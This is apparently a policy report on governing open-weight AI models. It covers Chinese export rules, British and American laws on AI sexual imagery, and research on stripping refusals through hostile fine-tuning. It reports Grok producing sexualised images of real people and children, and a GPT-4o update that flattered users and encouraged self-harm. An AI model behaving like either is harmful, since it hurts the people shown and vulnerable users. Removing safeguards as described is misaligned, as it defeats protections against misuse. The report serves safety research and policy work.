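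The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Whether a model could be exported would depend partly on its training data. Developers could not export models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and would need a licence to export models trained on the less sensitive "important data". These rules would apply to models of any size, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explanation by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

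Yuyuan Tantian also lists numerical criteria in the draft, including more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights) and performance among the world's top ten. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that exports of models above 2 trillion parameters would be restricted. Many large Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each token, which keeps the computation low. If a model with 2 trillion weights used 60 billion of them at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need:

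6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a ninth of the computing threshold, so a rule based only on operations would not cover a model that the parameter threshold would. Qwen3.8-27B is far below both thresholds.

The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Developers of new open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which a ministry spokesperson said would basically let them export as soon as they filed, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights altogether. The Chinese draft would leave developers almost as free to publish, but officials would learn of a release before it happened. An automatic licence presumably would not permit the export of banned technology, so a developer that had trained on core data would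 have to keep the weights in China.

Under a temporary rule in force since the day of the announcement, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The account said AI companies could continue to commercialise their products "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). This changed little for users abroad, who already had access to DeepSeek's models (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026).

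### One model at home and abroad

A company in Hangzhou might train a model with 2.5 trillion weights, publish the weights, and run a chatbot for people in mainland China. An American company could then download the weights and offer the model to customers in Germany.

| What happens | Service and labelling rules | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The Hangzhou company publishes the weights | Do not apply | Registration now; an automatic licence under the draft |
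| It runs a chatbot in mainland China | Apply in full | Do not apply |
| The American company hosts the model for Germans | Do not apply | Do not apply, because the weights are already public |

Chinese law therefore regulates the chatbot closely, gives officials notice of the release and does not reach the American host.

The result would be different if the Hangzhou company served the Germans itself. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Frankfurt would count as an export, while running it on the company's own cloud abroad could qualify for an automatic licence. If the Germans used the model through an API, an app or a website, the draft would not treat this as an export. The Interim Measures would not apply either, because the service would not be offered to the public in mainland China. The company could use its logs and filters to stop a German user from planning a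 cyberattack, but neither set of rules would require it to do so.

### Whether open release will continue

Chinese officials have both encouraged open release and warned about its risks. In September 2025, a national standards committee published version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that discusses how flaws in open-source models can spread to products built on them. President Xi Jinping made four points at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. The first was openness, including open source, and the second was that AI must be secure and controllable, according to the official summary on gov.cn (2026).

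Webster disagrees with observers who took the line on open source as a commitment to keep publishing weights. He points out that the phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates large language models. He also notes that Xi ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness with preventing loss of control.

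China gains a lot from open release, which brings its models into products around the world and helps its start-ups attract investors and staff. American chip controls limit these companies' computing power, so they struggle to serve many users while training new models. Releasing the weights lets other companies host the models for them. A Commerce Ministry official said in September that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads (Yangcheng Pai, *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次*, 2026). That is far more than Lambert and Brand had counted by March, so the ministry probably used a much broader measure. Beijing also cites open source in arguing for a larger role in global AI governance, according to Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026). American proposals to restrict Chinese models could reduce some of these benefits.

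The argument that control will tighten depends mainly on what future models can do. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change might be imminent as models such as Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 approached the best closed ones. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt the change, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. An American and British government analysis rated recent Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind, which may be why officials have not yet stepped in.

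The October draft fits Webster's account well because its cyber provisions respond to the danger he describes, while its automatic licence keeps the benefits of open release. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the proposal was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Open release will probably continue for now, but once developers have to file before publishing their strongest models, the government could tighten control simply by replacing the automatic licence with an ordinary one.

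### Dangers from use abroad

The Interim Measures offer people outside China little protection. They do not require a developer to test the weights it publishes if it runs no public service in China. Even for public services, the standard's list of 31 risks does not specifically include help with hacking or biological weapons, although broad entries such as endangering national security could cover some of it. A model could pass every test in the standard and still give useful technical help to a criminal abroad.

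The export proposal comes closer to addressing such dangers. The ministry's spokesperson justified the controls on malicious code partly by citing the risk that non-state groups could use it against critical infrastructure, and spoke of humanity's common security as well as China's. But it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write good malicious code or only technology built for that purpose. If it covers only purpose-built technology, a developer could publish a very capable general model with an automatic licence, and someone abroad could fine-tune it for attacks.

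Yuyuan Tantian defends openness on safety grounds. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights allow many more researchers and governments to look for dangers and build safety tools. But if outside testers get the weights only when they are published, everyone else gets them at the same time.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce risk after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right points. In China's system, the best point is the filing before release. Officials could use it to ask for tests of hacking and weapons-related abilities, including after malicious fine-tuning, and delay publication if the results were bad. An automatic licence issued almost immediately after filing leaves no time for this testing and review.

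## British and American laws on AI-generated sexual images

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made to generate images of child sexual abuse, but people may still possess a general-purpose image model. China's proposed export ban on technology for generating malicious code may similarly exclude general-purpose models that can also write such code. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 applies at a later stage, when someone publishes an intimate image of a real person without consent.

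### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and helps to remove it. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026).

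Still images have since increased sharply too. IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, which is about 2.8 times the monthly rate, according to Pandey's (2026) *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. In the same six months, children sent 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, more than in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

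These figures count what analysts and children reported, so they may partly reflect more searching and greater awareness. They also don't show how many of the images came from open-weight models. But the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) describes offenders who adapt off-the-shelf models and sell the results at a large profit. The IWF found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Anyone with such a model can keep generating new images of a child even after the IWF removes the old ones.

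### The British offence

British law already banned the images, whether they came from a camera or a computer. It did not ban the fine-tuned models, as a minister told Parliament in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Section 72 of the new Act fills this gap for England and Wales with two offences:

1. Making or adapting a "thing" for use for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation.
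2. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which clearly covers model weights. "Facilitating" probably also covers a small add-on file that contains only the changes from fine-tuning and does nothing without the original model. The government added "service" while the bill was in the House of Lords. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, welcomed the change because modern AI is often a cloud service rather than a program on a hard drive (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

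Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant ever generated an image, so the offence is in this sense a weight-based rule, although it depends on the purpose for which someone made or changed the weights. The data protection and copyright disputes depended on what a file contains or how its developer trained it. Under this offence, a file can be illegal even if it contains no recoverable photograph of a child.

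The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months also becomes subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, managers who consented to it are also guilty, and British nationals and companies can be prosecuted for what they do abroad. Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalent provisions. Scotland's covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, while the others extend to some drawings and cartoons. The Act also widens an older ban on "paedophile manuals" to include advice on creating such images.

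The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some of it took effect on June 29, as the law firm DWF explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In October, a government spokesperson told the press that Britain was "going further by banning" these models, but it is unclear from this whether the offence had taken effect by then.

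### Purpose-made and general-purpose weights

Suppose two people in Leeds download the same open-weight image model. One uses it to illustrate children's books, and the other fine-tunes it to generate abuse images. Only the second person commits the new offence, even if the unmodified model could also produce such images with some effort. The original developer does not commit it either. According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and targets people who optimise models for abuse.

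Modified models with several uses are harder to classify. Someone might remove a model's safeguards to generate legal pornography and then publish the result as an "uncensored" model. If others use it to generate abuse images, the publisher has not necessarily made it "for use for" creating them. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that purpose without evidence such as the training data, the description on the download page or the publisher's messages. A person who downloads the model and generates abuse images commits a crime by making the images, though perhaps not by possessing the model.

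An explanatory statement in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers says that people can still use general-purpose models to create abuse images, and proposes requiring providers of generative AI services to assess that risk. The IWF wants legislation that would require companies to develop safer models. In a poll it published in March 2026, 82% of British adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" systems are safe by design. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that "nothing is off the table", according to Pandey.

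Parliament had good reason not to base the crime on capability alone. Many general-purpose image models could probably produce illegal images after some modification, so banning possession of them would criminalize illustrators, researchers and hobbyists. Requiring developers to add safeguards is a more proportionate way to regulate these models, and the EU included such a requirement in its December 2026 ban on systems that generate such images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*.

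The EU may soon have a criminal rule like Britain's. In June 2026 its negotiators provisionally agreed to update the directive on child sexual abuse to address AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce abuse material (INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM*, 2026). Once the EU formally adopts the directive, member states will have to write it into their own criminal law.

Britain's new Act also targets "nudification" tools, which generate fake intimate images of real people. In October 2026 the Home Office issued police guidance on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*. As the title suggests, the offences apply to makers and suppliers, while the child abuse offence also applies to anyone who keeps such a tool.

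### Hosting sites and authorised testers

A person who receives an illegal model without asking for it has a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. So does someone who did not know what the file was and had no cause to suspect it. The defendant has to prove either defence. The second matters for ordinary users of open weights, who may download a derivative model under a harmless name and cannot tell from its weights what someone trained it to do.

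A site that stores users' models is not liable for hosting an illegal generator if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access after finding out. Sites therefore do not have to inspect every upload, but they can become liable if they ignore a specific warning. The police or the IWF can make a model much harder to find by notifying a few large sites.

There are also defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for people working on online safety with Ofcom, the communications regulator. These were not enough for AI developers, who may have to try generating abuse images to find out whether a model can produce them. A successful test creates an illegal image. The Act therefore contains a separate "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorise organisations to check models. According to the factsheet, ministers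 can permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as testing their capabilities to prevent future crime.

This provision allows testing but does not require developers to arrange it. Testing is most useful before publication, while the developer can still correct every copy. The need for permission also limits one of the usual safety benefits of open weights, because only authorised organisations can safely check a published model for this flaw.

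### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, or to threaten to do so. The law covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are computer-generated or altered images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three years for images of children.

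The criminal offence has further conditions. For example, if a forged image depicts an adult, the prosecution must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. The offence does not cover images of people who do not exist, although other federal laws apply to some sexual images of fictional children.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against platforms that don't comply.

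Neither the victim nor the platform needs to know who made the image or with which model. The removal duty therefore suits images from open-weight models, because it applies no matter how many times a model has been modified. But it starts only after publication, and 48 hours is long enough for an image to spread through a school. Someone with a model at home can also generate a slightly different image, which may require a new request.

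Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid trouble with the FTC. The deadline leaves little time to check a complaint, and the law gives people no formal way to contest the removal of their posts. This is a real drawback, especially for journalists and for adults who publish their own images, but it affects particular posts, and AI developers remain free to publish their models.

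Britain has adopted a similar duty alongside its ban on tools. Its new Act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours and makes individuals criminally liable for failures to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

### The Grok images of early 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok was made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. Grok posted many of the edited images publicly under the original photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

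Authorities responded under several different laws:

| Authority | Action in early 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok in January | National rules on online content |
| Ofcom, Britain | Opened an investigation of X on January 12 | Online Safety Act |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then demanded on January 16 that xAI stop | State laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images |
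| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X on January 26 | Digital Services Act |
| British and Irish data protection authorities | Opened inquiries in February | Data protection law |

On January 9, X restricted Grok's image feature on the network to paying subscribers, which British ministers considered inadequate. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block such requests in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access to Grok. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the new measures still obtained sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people did not consent.

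As with the later US order to Anthropic, pressure worked quickly because one company ran the model on its own servers. Investigations under these laws usually take many months, so the threat of enforcement and bad publicity brought the immediate improvement before any final ruling.

The two laws compared here played little part. The Take It Down Act's removal duty did not take effect until May. Section 72 was still a bill, and it would have been a poor fit because xAI had not made Grok to generate abuse images. Ofcom could investigate X as a platform, but it said the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate image creation in the separate Grok app.

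Britain then tightened its rules on outputs. Offences covering intimate images took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. They make it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody publishes it. The Crime and Policing Act also requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026).

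### A modified model at home

None of the pressure on X would have worked against a person who runs an open-weight image model on their own computer. There is no operator to warn and no account to close, and the EU's duty to mark AI-generated images depends on software that this person can leave out. The British offence and the Take It Down Act apply at different points:

| What the person does | British offence on image generators | Take It Down Act |
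|---|---|---|
| Downloads a general-purpose image model | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Fine-tunes it to generate child abuse images | Applies, even if they never run it | Does not apply |
| Gives or sells the modified weights to others | Applies | Does not apply |
| Generates an image and keeps it | Does not cover the image, but older British law does | Does not apply |
| Posts a realistic fake of an identifiable person | Does not cover the image, but other British laws do | Can apply, and the platform must remove the image on request |

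The British offence allows police to act before anyone has made an image. If they find a purpose-made model but no pictures on a suspect's computer, they no longer have to treat the model as legal. But they usually need a tip, a payment record or evidence from another case to start a search. Under the new border powers, officers who reasonably suspect that a traveller is carrying abuse material can require them to unlock a phone or laptop for a scan, which takes about 15 seconds. The scan recognises only material already in a police database, according to the factsheet, so it would not detect a newly modified model.

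Sellers are easier to find than private users because they have to advertise and take payment. Arresting one seller may also prevent many buyers from getting the file. The offence will therefore probably affect the trade in purpose-made models more than it affects people who make their own.

American law on private use is less settled. Federal law bans possession of images altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct. The Constitution gives some protection to wholly fictional images. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against a man accused of generating obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. Charges of producing and distributing the images went ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

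## Experiments on whether safeguards last in released weights

Britain's new offence applies once someone has adapted an image model for abuse. Lawmakers could instead require developers to release only models that resist such adaptation, but developers could comply only if safeguards in the weights survived further training by others. Researchers have tested such safeguards mainly on language models, where the main worries are biological weapons and hacking.

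### How easily refusals disappear

Developers fine-tune language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training can undo this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies with every request but is badly damaged is of little use to a criminal.

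Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but in a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93. Two of the nine kinds of tampering weakened refusals even though they used only harmless training material. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore make it less safe by accident. This may take far less computing power than the amount at which the EU's one-third rule gives a modifier a developer's duties.

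### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can use a method called TAR to protect a model's refusals. They simulate hostile fine-tuning during training and adjust the weights so that the attack achieves less. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered one model's worst score by 0.12. But that model's score on the general knowledge test had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, partly because it no longer gave answers in the required format.

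They also applied seven protective methods, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some methods helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the models protected by Booster or a version of TAR still scored at least 0.82.

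These results fit a wider pattern. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of methods, the best ones last for only several hundred steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). This can happen even when inventors are careful, because they have to choose which attacks to test, whereas an attacker can study the published file and keep trying until something works. Regulators should therefore rely more on tests by outsiders than on a developer's own results.

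### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are fragile because the knowledge they withhold is still in the model's weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous biology at all. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. In another version, they used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and put back those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

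The researchers tested the models on questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those pre-trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and unrelated subjects. The team then fine-tuned them on the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pre-training.

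That is a large improvement, but it doesn't make an attack expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run takes close to ten hours on a single advanced chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a hundred training steps could easily run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset might require rare expertise. Nobody has measured how much of an obstacle obtaining the text would be.

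Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and supplied the abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, so a search tool could give a filtered model some of the information removed from its training data. A further safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects reduced this problem, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. The danger is smaller if the user could have found and understood the paper without help.

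Filtering also does not seem to work against every kind of harm. It can keep out precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but a model does not need such knowledge to insult people or be willing to help with crimes. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Removing everything useful for breaking into computers might leave a model unable to help secure them.

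### Newer results from 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens in the training data instead of whole documents, which preserves more harmless text. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than these.

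Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further in November by using some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical text that raised the prediction error, L, instead of lowering it. In simplified form:

new w = old w + c × η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the usual step size and c enlarges the reverse step, to three times the usual size for the biggest model. That model, which has about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone. With the reverse steps, the attack needed about 20 times as many tokens. General abilities declined little, though performance in biology fell somewhat more.

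In absolute terms, the attack was still tiny. By the usual rule of thumb, it took:

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in about half a minute. But the protected model remained worse at answering medical questions than the filtered one, even after a much longer attack. The figures can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien's team asked a larger model questions. A law that required resistance to a certain number of tokens would also have to specify the test.

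The least encouraging result concerns specialised biology models, which developers usually publish with open weights. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained models to predict the properties of proteins and left viral proteins out of the data. This made the largest model, with 3 billion weights, clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but left it about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. Larger models cost more to restore, but filtering offers little lasting protection if an attacker can easily get the missing data.

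### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer cannot count on its safeguards surviving, so it needs to know what its model could do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

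The researchers first removed the model's refusals, after which it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its other abilities. Next they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, and to solve hacking exercises in a controlled environment. On one set of questions about making biological weapons, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the version meant for release would not have revealed this ability.

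OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions on which the company based its decision:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat?
2. Would publication significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology?

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered version of gpt-oss did not reach the company's High capability level. The altered model generally performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, although the two scored about the same on average in tests run with the non-profit SecureBio. Neither model completed an attack on simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most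 biology tests.

This was a much better basis for a decision than counting refusals, but it had weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and that better software around the model might have improved its performance. They did not fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI also set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the results. Wallace and colleagues warn, as Bengio and colleagues do, that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, so developers should consider the absolute risk too.

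OpenAI had also halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no clear effect on its performance in biology. *Deep Ignorance* removed far more of the relevant text, so the two results are compatible. But OpenAI's result suggests that a duty simply to "filter" training data would achieve little unless someone checked the effect.

The tests take a lot of expert time, and few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. OpenAI's conclusion applies only to gpt-oss and the models of mid-2025, and developers have since published much more capable weights.

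### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

In July 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measured the gap by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates.

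AISI used two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels from technical beginner to expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second consisted of simulated networks that a model had to break into without human help. In one of them, a complete attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI normally ran each model ten times on this network and averaged its progress.

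| Open-weight model | Result on short tasks | Result on the 32-step attack | Estimated cost of one run at the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

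A run with either Opus model cost about $85. The open models' refusals hardly got in the way of the tests.

AISI considers the short tasks stronger evidence because it had many more of them. Its simulated networks also lacked defenders who might notice an intruder, so a model that succeeded there could not necessarily break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and probably underestimated them slightly. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and no one can tell from the July results how soon open models will match them.

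The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If testers find that a new closed model can carry out a kind of attack, companies and governments may have only a few months to fix the relevant weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no working safeguards. Tests of closed models are therefore useful for policy on open ones.

### The trial with 153 novices

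High scores on computer-based tests do not show that a model would help someone do harm in the physical world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on this question. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the usual safety filters, as an open-weight model might.

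Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), although this difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

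The result does not prove that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. Because it involved only novices, it provides little evidence about how much AI could help a trained biologist.

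The trial's models are also out of date. Participants struggled with one task partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. AISI reports that models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems, and that open models in general trail closed ones by four to eight months. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are therefore probably more capable than the closed ones the novices used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is still good evidence that test scores can overstate how much models help in practice, and repeating it with current models would be more informative than arguing over the old figures.

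### What only a hosted service can do

After release, the operator of a hosted service can still monitor requests, check who its customers are, block accounts, patch the model and withdraw it. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after users and outside testers found that it flattered people excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

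These controls are far from perfect. Rathi and Radford point out that people have bypassed the filters of hosted services with few resources, and that some services also let customers fine-tune a model, which creates problems similar to those of open weights. But an operator that discovers such an attack can respond and may learn who was responsible.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor requests and close accounts. Laws on these companies could therefore reduce casual misuse of open models. They would do less to stop a determined attacker, who can run the model on a private computer once a host blocks the account.

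Casper's team recommends giving people access in stages before publishing the weights, a measure that the EU's Code of Practice also lists. The early stages would have to include some hostile fine-tuning, since ordinary customers' requests do not show what the model could do after someone modifies it.

### Duties that have to apply before release

The experiments support the conclusion that some legal duties on developers of very capable open-weight models work only if they apply before publication, because nothing the developer does later can affect every copy. The clearest example is a duty to test the model with the changes others could make, such as removing its refusals and adding tools like web search. As with attempts to extract personal data, a failed attack shows only that the model resists that attack, so outside testers should have time to try their own.

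A duty to filter training data would have to apply earlier still. If a developer discovers just before release that its model contains too much information about making pathogens, it may have to train a new one from scratch. Before pre-training starts, regulators would therefore need to agree with developers on what pathogen data to leave out. Incident reports and bans on using a model for fraud or fake images can still work after release because they do not depend on controlling the weights.

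A law requiring refusals to survive fine-tuning would go too far at present. No developer is known to have achieved this in a capable model, so the law would effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. A more practical test would be how dangerous the model is once the refusals are gone. If it could not do much harm even then, weak safeguards would be a poor reason to prohibit its release.

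The evidence does not show how much danger is acceptable or who should decide. Researchers have tested most of the protective methods only on small models and harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, and the methods may work better or worse on a model a hundred times larger. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. That could help, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open weights, but no method yet reliably withstands a well-equipped attacker.

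## The American dispute in 2026 over limits on open-weight release

No known safeguard reliably survives hostile fine-tuning, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to act before the developer publishes the weights. In 2024 the United States decided not to restrict publication yet. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models and keep the option of limiting them later. A powerful Chinese model revived the question of whether to restrict publication in July 2026.

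### NTIA's advice to wait

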